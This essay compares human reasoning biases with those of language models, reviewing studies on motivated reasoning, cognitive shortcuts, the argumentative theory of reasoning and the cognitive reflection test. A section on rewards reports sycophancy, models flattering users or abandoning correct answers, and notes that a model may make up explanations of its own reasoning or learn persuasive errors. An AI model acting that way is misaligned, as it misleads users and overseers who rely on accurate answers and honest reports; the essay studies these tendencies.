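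Prior beliefs can strongly affect people's conclusions where no loyalty is at stake. One table in an experiment with 1,500 Americans, reported in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with influenza had a dry cough. Participants saw one of two versions with opposite results, yet 86 per cent concluded that the cough was more common with COVID-19. Maguire and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on masks, lockdowns, vaccines or the drug hydroxychloroquine, even though they collected the data days before the 2020 presidential election.

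Similarly, in Kahan's original data, people with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed the ban raising crime than when it showed the ban lowering crime. Kahan and his colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people on both sides expected such a ban to fail.

Relying on prior beliefs can also be rational when the source of the evidence might be wrong. Suppose two people read about a study which found that gun bans raise crime, and both think such studies get the direction of the effect right 70 per cent of the time. One was 90 per cent sure beforehand that bans reduce crime. By Bayes' rule, she should now think there is a 79 per cent chance that the study is wrong (0.9 × 0.3, divided by 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The other was 90 per cent sure that bans raise crime, and should put that chance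 at about 5 per cent. They disagree sharply about the same study, although neither has engaged in motivated reasoning.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tried to separate the two explanations by measuring what people already believed about the facts. Across three studies, political identity still affected people's reasoning after the researchers controlled for those beliefs. Greater ability fairly consistently strengthened the effect of prior beliefs, but not the effect of identity. Their explanation therefore replaces Kahan's account of what ability does, but is still compatible with a bias that comes from identity.

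Yu and Opfer's results fit this explanation. Numeracy increased the bias when they classified their 1,000 participants by earlier attitude to gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity. This evidence is weaker because they registered their plan only after analysing data from the first 429 people.

All these studies compare people of differing ability, who also differ in other ways. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) instead varied how much people could think. Participants rated arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Some, chosen at random, had to answer within 28 seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory. Those free to think gave ratings that matched their prior beliefs about the climate more closely. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, thinking more did not increase the effect of party. *Motivated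 Reasoning*, a talk at the 2025 SIPS psychology conference, announced plans to repeat the experiment.

Maguire and colleagues quote Kahan's reply to this objection. If loyalty shapes both what a person already believes and how she weighs new evidence, controlling statistically for her prior beliefs would remove some of the effect that researchers are trying to measure. Bago and colleagues answer that beliefs also come from family, experience and judgments about whom to trust, and that people's beliefs often differ from their party's. They cite a survey in which 53 per cent of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree.

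Data from Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that political loyalty has some effect apart from prior beliefs. Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. An answer that matched a person's prior beliefs had an advantage of about 6 points. But survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8.1 points may reflect beliefs the questions missed.

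Whatever its source, the bias is an error in this task. As Gustafsson and colleagues point out, the question is what the numbers in the table show, and a reader's opinion about the world is irrelevant to that.

### Ability and the direction of errors

These experiments give good evidence that people favour their own side when they read political data, but not that greater ability makes this bias worse. They therefore give little reason to expect AI systems to become more partisan as they become more capable. If a model favoured one side, and capability affected it as numeracy affected people in the largest study, a more capable model would read both welcome and unwelcome data more accurately, but the gap in accuracy between the two would stay the same.

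A stronger model's errors can look more one-sided than a weaker model's even when its bias is no larger. Suppose a weak model misreads 50 of 100 tables with politically welcome results and 59 of 100 with unwelcome ones, while a stronger model misreads 15 and 24. The gap is 9 percentage points for both. But tables with unwelcome results account for 54 per cent of the weak model's errors and 62 per cent of the stronger model's, so anyone who examined only the errors could wrongly conclude that capability had increased the bias.

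## Causes of the human gap and which of them language models share

If greater ability does little to reduce a bias, something other than a lack of ability must cause it. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich attributes such errors to people avoiding effortful thinking and lacking some of the knowledge that good reasoning needs. His other work divides these causes further and adds harmful beliefs as another. A language model may share only some of these causes, or make the same errors from different ones.

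### Saving effort

Stanovich uses a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque to illustrate how people avoid effort. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 per cent of people choose "cannot be determined", because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George. If she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her.

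Most people can work through both cases when they know they have to, for instance because "cannot be determined" is not among the options. Otherwise they make the easier inference, and people with high IQs do so almost as often as everyone else. Stanovich puts the correlation between IQ and avoiding such shortcuts at 0.20 to 0.30. He attributes the shortcuts to people being "cognitive misers". Deliberate thought is slow, takes concentration and interferes with whatever else they are doing, so they tend to use an easier method even when it is less accurate.

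A language model doesn't have these reasons to save effort. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, never tires and has nothing else to attend to. But its developers pay for the computation, and may limit how long it reasons or train it to be brief. It may also stop reasoning early because the reasoning in the human text it learned from stops early. A model that answers "cannot be determined" makes the same mistake as a cognitive miser, though not necessarily to save effort or computation.

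### Not noticing that an answer needs checking

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (2020), Stanovich distinguishes people who never notice that their first answer might be wrong from people who notice and give it anyway. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer to the Linda problem but kept feeling that she couldn't be just a bank teller. Most people who get the problem wrong feel no such conflict. Pennycook (2015) also attributes bias to both failures.

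In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) propose an explanation for why some people check their answers and others don't. On their account, a person's confidence in an answer builds as she thinks, and she gives the answer once her confidence passes a threshold. A tempting answer comes easily, so confidence in it rises fast. To measure the threshold, they had 250 psychology students diagnose patients with a fictional virus and choose between treating each patient and ordering a blood test. Students who reasoned well did better on typical bias tasks, and so did students who were less confident in general or set a higher threshold. Jackson and colleagues propose that people differ only in how readily they check for errors, not in their capacity to detect them, so an able person who quickly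 feels sure may never use that capacity.

Language models make errors that look similar. In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash only 50 metres away. The first post showed the answers of four chat assistants, which all advised walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Once a person realises that the car has to come along, the distance no longer matters. But it affected all seven models' answers much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only added a roughly constant push toward driving. The six models that recommended walking 100 metres switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The unstated fact affected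 the models' answers, but too little, which is closer to Gould's losing struggle than to a complete failure to notice.

Stronger models more often make the opposite mistake. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in one fact, such as whether the object is a couch or a lamp, so that an unstated constraint applies in only one version. The five strongest of ten models missed the constraint at most 4 per cent of the time. But where it did not apply, all ten still acted on it in 12 to 39 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for human raters. The human figure somewhat understates human error, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Still, a model that favours the cautious option can pass the car-wash question without taking the car into account.

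### When a cue lets ability help

In Stanovich's account of when intelligence reduces bias, a person avoiding a tempting error must know the relevant rule, notice that her first answer conflicts with it, and hold that answer back while she works out a better one. Intelligence mainly helps with the last step. People taking an IQ test can tell that quick intuition won't be enough, and so can people told to assume that false premises are true. Without such a cue, able people often don't reach the step where their ability would help.

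Suppose that 90 per cent of more able people and 60 per cent of less able people find the right answer if they check, and that nobody finds it without checking. If the instructions make everyone check, the two groups' success rates differ by 30 percentage points. If only one person in ten in each group checks, 9 per cent of the more able and 6 per cent of the less able succeed, a difference of 3 points. Ability still helps those who check as much as before, but it now predicts very little about who gets the answer right.

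This would explain why, in the studies described earlier, ability reduced belief bias but not one-sidedness about abortion, because only the belief-bias problems included an instruction that gave the cue. It would also explain why Stanovich and West find framing and anchoring largely unrelated to intelligence when each version of a question is shown to a different group.

However, the correlation without an explicit instruction is not always zero. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich gives correlations with ability of 0.45 to 0.55 for probabilistic reasoning and for avoiding belief bias, and 0.25 to 0.35 for avoiding framing and anchoring effects. The account would also be hard to refute if psychologists decided whether a task contained a cue only after seeing the correlation. A fairer test is to add or remove the cue within one task and keep everything else the same.

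If models also need a cue in the task before they use an ability they have, they should do well on bias problems that are easy to recognise and worse on problems without such a cue. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59 per cent on 20 problems chosen because intuition gives the wrong answer. The models were also nearly perfect on most of the famous paradoxes, but their performance fell by more than 20 per cent on average when the researchers disguised the same problems.

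The gap between 96 and 59 per cent is weak evidence for the prediction, since the counterintuitive problems may be harder. The disguised paradoxes are better evidence, but a famous problem gives a model both a cue and a remembered solution. Adding a warning to an unfamiliar problem could separate their effects. If models lack only the cue, the warning should restore their accuracy.

Li and colleagues' results on prompts offer little support for that idea. They tried three prompts on four models, and the model got better at telling when the constraint applied in only one of the twelve comparisons. One prompt had raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 percentage points on questions where the constraint always applied, but it did not help the model tell those questions from ones where the constraint did not apply. The prompt may only have made the model more cautious.

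### Missing knowledge

The psychologist David Perkins coined the word "mindware" for the rules and knowledge that people retrieve to reason well, such as the laws of probability. An intelligent person can lack mindware because nobody taught it to her. This is one way to get the virus problem wrong, because someone who has never learned to combine a test result with the rarity of the disease can't correct her first answer by thinking harder.

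Models share this cause least. Their training text explains probability and logic repeatedly, and a score of 96 per cent on textbook exercises suggests they have few gaps in the basics. A rule that someone has practised enough also takes no effort to apply. As Stanovich points out, the right answer can then come to mind first, so there is no wrong answer to suppress.

But a well-practised rule can tempt people to apply it where it gives the wrong answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. The contestant then doubles her chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining door. In a version by Avena and colleagues, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. He opens a door that she didn't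 choose and that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

Several models recommended switching, but now she should stay. Her first choice was equally likely to be the special sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. If she chose the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If she chose the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it, and if she chose the car, the chance that he would reveal it was one in two. The probability that she already has the special sheep is therefore 1/(1 + 0 + 0.5), or two-thirds. The models that got this wrong had the relevant knowledge but applied it to a problem it didn't fit.

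### Harmful beliefs

Some learned beliefs directly cause irrational thinking. Stanovich and West give astrology as an example. When an intelligent person reasons badly because of such a belief, a course in logic may not help much. Stanovich calls these beliefs "contaminated mindware" and argues that a belief can spread without being true or helping its holder, for example because nobody can test it.

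He also thinks that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person. Someone who is very one-sided about one issue isn't especially likely to be one-sided about another, and some beliefs provoke far more bias than others. This would help explain why intelligence doesn't predict myside bias. Loyalty to a group may also protect a belief from criticism.

A language model learns both from texts that spread such harmful beliefs and from texts that refute them. It is less clear whether a model rejects good arguments against these beliefs, as people who hold them do. Models can also make the opposite mistake of accepting bad arguments for a wrong answer. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to each problem, along with another model's mistaken reasoning for it, the tested models' average accuracy fell by 34 per cent relative to their earlier scores.

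### Best performance and usual performance

People may perform differently when told to do their best than they usually do. In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli reported that supermarket cashiers' top speed at processing items barely predicted their usual speed. Intelligence tests measure best performance. In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich distinguishes the computing power that these tests measure from thinking dispositions, such as how willing someone is to consider evidence against her view. A person with a lot of computing power may not be inclined to use it.

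Benchmarks come close to measuring a model's best performance, because their questions are clear and have definite answers. A model's answers depend heavily on how people word their requests, so its usual performance may be worse, though not because of reluctance.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked four models to make thousands of arbitrary choices, first directly and then in everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Asked for a random popular butterfly, one small model named the monarch every time, and it still did so in 93 per cent of scenarios. Asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 per cent of direct requests but in only 13 per cent of scenarios. On average the models had a dominant answer to 53 per cent of the direct requests, and only a quarter of these preferences persisted in the scenarios.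 These choices have no right answer, so the results are evidence about consistency, not judgment. But a bias that researchers find with one wording may be absent from most of a model's ordinary work, and a bias they don't find may equally be present there.

### Where models' biases come from

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky set out to separate three possible sources of cognitive bias in models: pretraining, the example answers that developers use in fine-tuning (an early part of post-training), and chance. They used two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because the training data for both are public.

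To measure the effect of chance, they fine-tuned each model three times on its own examples, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. The scores varied somewhat from run to run, but their averages still correlated with the original models' scores, at 0.49 and 0.59. They then fine-tuned each model on the other's examples, again with three seeds, so that they had every combination of the two pretrained models and the two sets of examples.

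Their tests covered 32 biases. Each test compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to induce the bias. For anchoring, the neutral question was what percentage the model would allocate to some purpose. The other version first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no systematic effect.

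Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same examples, which suggests that the fine-tuning examples were not the main source of the biases. The researchers grouped the models both ways and scored each grouping on a measure that is near 0 when groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are tight and well separated. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, and grouping by fine-tuning examples scored 0.028. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other developers had fine-tuned.

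A score of 0.104 still means the groups overlapped a great deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the result may not be due to their pretraining text alone. Fine-tuning also had large effects. The original fine-tuning moved T5's score on one measure of belief bias from −0.03 to 0.50, and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of each model kept the same direction as before. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves hidden tendencies, which fine-tuning brings out.

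Vo and colleagues followed a newer model, Olmo 3, through all its training stages. Preferences that survived rewording affected 9.8 per cent of requests after pretraining and 12.6 per cent at the end of training. The share of requests affected by preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent, so post-training added many new tendencies.

They also report that the surviving preferences are harder to remove. Further fine-tuning reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and the others by 10.3. But if these falls started from the 10.8 and 25.0 per cent that Vo and colleagues measured after the first stage of fine-tuning, both kinds fell by about two-fifths, and neither was harder to remove than the other.

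Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that one small model developed stereotypes about social groups within the first 7 per cent of pretraining. The stereotypes tended to be stronger when the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. Stereotypes differ from reasoning errors, but a model could learn a common reasoning error from its pretraining text in a similar way.

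A model may therefore show a human bias without sharing its cause. People say that the ball costs 10 pence because they don't bother to check. A model that has read this answer often enough could repeat it for reasons unrelated to saving effort, and one that has read enough explanations of the puzzle could give the right answer without checking either. Itzhak and colleagues leave open which features of pretraining matter, so copying is a plausible but unestablished explanation of their result. If it is right, the human correlation between ability and a bias is weak evidence about whether more capable models will have that bias, which would depend more on what the training text contains and what later training rewards.

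### Biases as a sensible use of limited computation

Some biases may be the best strategies available to a mind with limited resources. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue for this view, which is known as resource rationality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the idea in terms of decision theory, in which an agent chooses how to think by weighing the results it expects against the resources that thinking would use.

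Anchoring may occur because people stop adjusting an estimate when more thought is no longer worth the effort. Suppose someone starts from a number that is 100 too high, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. She loses one point for each unit of error in her final estimate and five points for each step she takes. She should stop after four steps, with an error of 6.25, because a fifth would remove only about 3 more units. Her estimate is still too high, on the side of the anchor, even though she stopped at the best time. If she loses only one point per step, she should take six steps, which reduce the error to about 1.6.

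This is the reasoning behind Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that machines with spare computing power might avoid some human biases. It also implies that a system with different limits should have different biases. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that people and language models share some biases because both take in information in sequence and have limited access to what comes later. A bias with that origin might remain even if developers removed every example of it from the training text, which should eliminate a bias the model had merely copied.

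Models do not necessarily use limited computation sensibly, though. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models sets of six problems to solve on a shared budget, so they had to decide when to move on from each problem. Five of six leading models covered more than half of the problems, but only one scored above 50 per cent on changing strategy in a resource-rational way. Researchers also need a measure of the effort thinking takes that is separate from the bias, in people as well as in models. Otherwise they could excuse any error by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort.

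### Which causes carry over

| Cause in people | Counterpart in models | Does it transfer? | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving mental effort | Limits on reasoning length, and shortcuts copied from text | Partly: models don't tire, but computation costs money | Vary the reasoning budget and see whether the bias shrinks as the budget grows |
| Not noticing that an answer needs checking | An obvious fact outweighs an unstated one | Partly: strong models more often apply a constraint that is absent | Use pairs of questions in which changing one fact reverses the right answer |
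| Missing mindware | Gaps in knowledge of probability or logic | Mostly not, though models can misapply familiar rules | Change a well-known problem so that its usual solution is wrong |
| Harmful beliefs that resist correction | False beliefs learned from text | The beliefs can; the resistance is uncertain | Give a model good and bad arguments against its answers and compare how often it changes them |
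| Usual performance below best performance | Answers that depend on wording and settings | The gap does, but not the human reason for it | Set the same problem as a marked test and as part of ordinary work |

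## The theory that reasoning evolved for argument, applied to models trained on human text

Stanovich treats one-sided reasoning as a failure. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that it is closer to the normal function of reasoning, because people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. If they are right, a language model trained on human text might pick up the habit of arguing for a side instead of looking for the truth.

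### Arguing lazily and listening strictly

The theory starts from the problem that people depend on what others tell them, but speakers may be mistaken or lying. Listeners who believe everything will be cheated, but they will miss a lot of useful information if they believe only trusted friends. Suppose a hunter says the herd has moved north, and her companion doubts it because he saw the herd in the south yesterday. If she shows him fresh tracks, he can accept her conclusion without having to trust her.

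The hunter needs arguments that support her claim, so the theory predicts myside bias when people produce arguments. It also predicts that their first arguments will be weak, because thinking of every objection in advance is hard work and the listener will raise the ones that matter. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018) about their book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber describe people who reason alone as both biased and lazy.

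Listeners should be more demanding, because a bad argument may mislead them. But they should also accept a good argument, or they would gain nothing by listening. When two people disagree, each can look for the arguments on one side and test those on the other, so neither has to think of everything. A bias that misleads someone thinking alone could therefore help a group.

This might also explain why intelligence does so little to reduce myside bias. If producing arguments is inherently one-sided, greater ability should make people better at it without making them more even-handed.

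### Solving the selection task in groups

On the four-card selection task, Mercier and Sperber put the success rate at about 10 per cent for people working alone and 80 per cent for groups, citing an experiment by Moshman and Geil. Other studies found smaller gains. Maciejovsky and Budescu reported a rise from 9 to 50 per cent, and Mercier and colleagues later reported a rise from 20 to 63 per cent.

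A single member who knows the answer could explain only part of the largest gain. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of solving the task, a group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including a solver (1 − 0.9⁵). Even if solvers always convinced everyone else, groups would succeed about half as often as Moshman and Geil's did. Mercier and Sperber's explanation is that several members often have part of the answer, and the group keeps the correct parts through discussion.

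Groups' success at reasoning seems to come more from arguments than from following whoever sounds most certain. In Trouche, Sander and Mercier's *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, many people working alone switched to the correct answer when given an argument against their own, with no confident colleague to follow. In Claidière, Trouche and Mercier's *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

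These problems all have an answer that someone can prove to the others. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups have a very mixed record on other kinds of task. When all the members already agree, discussion tends to make their opinions more extreme, because they give each other new reasons for the shared view and nobody challenges those reasons. People mostly need judgment for questions whose answers can't be proved, so the selection task probably makes group reasoning look better than it usually is.

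### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. In the study, 237 Americans chose one of five answers to each of five logic problems and explained their choices. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer.

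Afterwards, 53 per cent said they had noticed the swap. Of those who missed it, 56 per cent had rejected their own argument. As a group, they rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of their arguments for right ones, and the share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58 per cent of those who missed the swap rejected their own argument.

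The 56 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people choosing at random between the two answers would have rejected their own argument half the time, and some may have kept the other answer only because they thought it was theirs. The difference between 66 and 41 per cent is better evidence, since neither guessing nor loyalty to an answer would make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones. But it comes from only 108 people, and Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, suggests that some of them may not have paid much attention. The 108 were also weaker at the task, since 64 per cent of those who had solved the swapped problem noticed the swap, compared with 41 per cent of those who had not.

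### Objections to the theory

In one of the replies published alongside Mercier and Sperber's article, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran point out that if people reason in order to persuade, discussion should make them quicker to defend their views, not readier to change them. They suggest that private reasoning has the form of a debate but serves to work things out. Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson similarly ask how a group could arrive at the truth if its members are only defending their first impressions. Mercier and Sperber can answer that listeners change their minds when they hear a good argument, but this requires people to be fairly good at recognising truth when they evaluate arguments, however biased they are when they produce them.

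Wim De Neys doubts that people need an opponent to reason logically. Even people who get a problem wrong tend to take longer on it when their intuition conflicts with logic, which suggests that they are trying to follow the logic.

Jean-Louis Dessalles objects to the evolutionary story because natural selection favours individuals, and a speaker gains nothing by improving what everyone else knows. He thinks people argue to show off their skill at catching lies and errors. Jonathan Evans accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but says people have since used it for other things, such as imagining the consequences of nuclear war and deciding not to start one. John Fox, who designed AI systems to support medical decisions, adds that a system benefits from keeping track of its reasons even when it works alone, because it can then question its earlier conclusions.

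For language models, Evans's objection matters more than Dessalles's, because models learn from what people write now, whatever reasoning was originally for. If people also reason to plan, prove and investigate, they leave written records of that reasoning too.

Deanna Kuhn's reply bears on whether training can change the habit. She had young adolescents practise debating over several months. When they later wrote essays alone on a new topic, they discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides more often than a comparison group did. If practice makes people less one-sided, further training might do the same for a model.

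### What a model could learn from advocates

Advertisements, opinion columns and legal briefs argue for one side. Writers also tend to leave out the objections that made them hesitate, so written text may be more one-sided than the thinking behind it. Pretraining is a likely source of other biases in models, and it could also be a source of one-sidedness.

However, the training text includes advocates for every side. A model that learns to predict arguments both for and against gun control has to be able to continue either, so it can learn from advocates to argue for whichever side fits the context. This differs from myside bias, in which a person favours the same side in many situations because it is her own.

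In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how to convince one's parents to buy a new smartphone, and it offered a one-sided strategy. When they asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it listed considerations such as the child's maturity and the family's finances. They criticise the first reply for not questioning the request. But they had asked for help with persuasion, and one pair of prompts is weak evidence of a general tendency.

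People also often criticise each other's arguments in writing, such as in book reviews, court judgments and replies to scientific papers, and a model could learn from these to evaluate arguments. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, hypothesised that models had already learned how to argue from human communication, and that prompts could draw on this skill. They had nine models write arguments about each possible answer to a question and then pick the answer with the strongest case. This beat an ordinary chain of thought in 47 of 81 comparisons.

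That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tried two versions of the method and counted a win if either came out ahead. If all three methods were equally good, one of the two new ones would come first in two-thirds of the comparisons, or 54. The method did help on a test of telling good arguments from bad ones, where one small model's score rose from 50 to 81 out of 100. Larger models did not always gain more, and the researchers suggest as a possible reason that more capable models may sometimes deceive themselves by arguing for a wrong answer when they already know enough to give the right one.

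### Rewards for agreement and rewards for truth

Human ratings in post-training create a different problem, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Even a slight preference among raters can produce it. Suppose that when a user is wrong, raters choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that doesn't in 55 per cent of comparisons. A model trained hard to win such comparisons would learn to agree almost always, because agreeing is more likely to win each one.

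In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

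In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people defend their own views and are hard to convince, whereas a sycophantic model gives up its answer too easily. Its reasoning may still count as motivated if it looks for support for whatever the user thinks. But it would do so for a user on either side, and the cause would be the training reward, not an inherited habit of defending its own opinion.

Training that rewards correct answers works against both faults when the answers can be checked. A program that fails its tests gets no reward, however persuasively the model describes it. But a model that reaches the right answer can still make up its explanation of how it got there.

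### A test of the theory in debates between models

Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, tests whether models benefit from debate the way the theory predicts people do. In the main experiment, four models answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, such as those about swallowing gum. The models ranged from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). Each model chose one of four answers, criticised the other models' answers and then revised its own. They repeated the criticism and revision for four rounds, and Pecher ran the whole debate three times.

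The group's scores rose and moved closer together. When the critics supplied irrelevant text instead of criticism, the larger models' scores hardly changed and the smaller models' scores fell. Models that revised their answers alone scored about the same as before. In another experiment, groups of four identical models did not improve, whether the model was small, medium or large.

Pecher concludes that the models' debates follow the principles of Mercier and Sperber's theory, and that a diverse group is necessary. But in a mixed group, weaker models can also learn from a stronger one. When Pecher put four different small models together, their scores tended to fall. Four different medium-sized models improved modestly, and some large ones came close to a perfect score. Differences between models seem to help only when the models are able enough to recognise a good argument. Many other theories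 would predict the same, because reasoners who make different mistakes can correct each other regardless of why reasoning evolved. Pecher also did not compare the debates with a majority vote on the first answers, which might have produced some of the same gain.

The evidence that models judge others more strictly than themselves is weak. Pecher compared debating with revising alone on ten questions, and reports 18 more correct answers in the debates. The published table adds up to 16, including a lead of 2 out of 40 answers before any debate. Once the debates began, the lead averaged 3.5 out of 40 per round. The largest model did worse debating than alone in every round. The prompt also told critics to point out errors, so their strictness may have come from the instructions. Showing a model its own argument labelled as another model's would be closer to the human experiment.

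Good criticism tended to precede right answers. By Pecher's figures, the model under criticism then gave the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time when a critic had supported it (0.513/0.573), and 53 per cent of the time when a critic had not. Some of this difference must come from easy questions, on which both the critics and the model are likely to be right. The comparison with irrelevant criticism is better evidence that the content of the arguments mattered, although Pecher ran no significance tests.

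In a separate test, Pecher had a fixed panel of eight models criticise one model at a time:

| Model and number of parameters | Correct at first (%) | Correct after three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 50.7 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 3, 12 billion | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 10.3 | 22.3 |

The smallest Gemma model started more than 20 points behind the largest and finished ahead of it. The panel included much larger models that were probably right more often than not, so a model that simply gave in to its critics would also have improved, and the result may not mean that the smaller model was better at judging when to change its mind. In Pecher's transcripts from the main experiment, a majority that agreed on a wrong answer often won over models that had started with the right one. A test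 of judgment would need to include panels that argue for wrong answers, to see whether a model resists them as well as it accepts correct criticism.

### Persuading others without misleading oneself

Models are now very good at producing persuasive arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

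Mercier and Sperber argue that a person who keeps looking for reasons to support her view may become more confident than the evidence justifies. Persuasion experiments can't show whether this happens to a model, because they measure changes in the listener. A model could write a moving appeal for a charity and then, asked in a separate conversation how effective the charity is, give the same estimate as before. To show that the model had misled itself, researchers would need to show that arguing for the charity had raised its own estimate without good reason. Success at persuasion also doesn't mean that the arguments were false, since accurate facts can persuade people too.

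Persuasive skill could still make a model less accurate through its training. When raters cannot check an answer, they may reward the most convincing one, so a more persuasive model will be rewarded more often for wrong answers. It could then learn to make convincing errors even if its own arguments never misled it.

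## What human rationality tests measure when a language model takes them

Psychologists designed rationality tests for people and interpret the scores using what they know about how people think, so the same score from a language model may mean something different. The cognitive reflection test is a good example, because researchers still disagree about what it measures in people and have given versions of it to several generations of models.

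### The cognitive reflection test

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a test of three short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best known is the bat-and-ball problem described earlier. In this version, the bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

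In another question, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (5 minutes, not 100). In the last, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people have to say when it covered half the lake (day 47, not day 24).

Of 3,428 people, mostly American students, 17 per cent got all three questions right and 33 per cent got none. Some who answered 5 cents had first written 10 cents and crossed it out, but nobody had done the reverse. People also did far better on a problem that needs the same algebra but has no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

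Scores on the test correlated at 0.44 with overall SAT scores, 0.46 with the mathematics part and 0.24 with the verbal part. The test may therefore mostly measure skill with numbers. Sinayev and Peters (2015) argued in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* that numerical ability explains why people who score well on the test show fewer biases.

Researchers from both sides of this dispute later ran a joint study, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). They gave 4,407 people eight questions with tempting wrong answers and eight ordinary mathematics questions of similar difficulty. The two scores correlated at 0.75, but scores on the questions with tempting answers better predicted people's beliefs, their choices about time and risk, and their answers to trick questions that need no mathematics.

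The researchers then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, and the new scores behaved more like those of an ordinary mathematics test. The test therefore seems to measure both numerical skill and how readily people notice their mistakes without being told.

A language model might also pass because it has already seen the answers. Prior exposure matters less for people. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) followed 14,053 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test up to 25 times, and found that each exposure added only 0.024 correct answers on average (*The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*).

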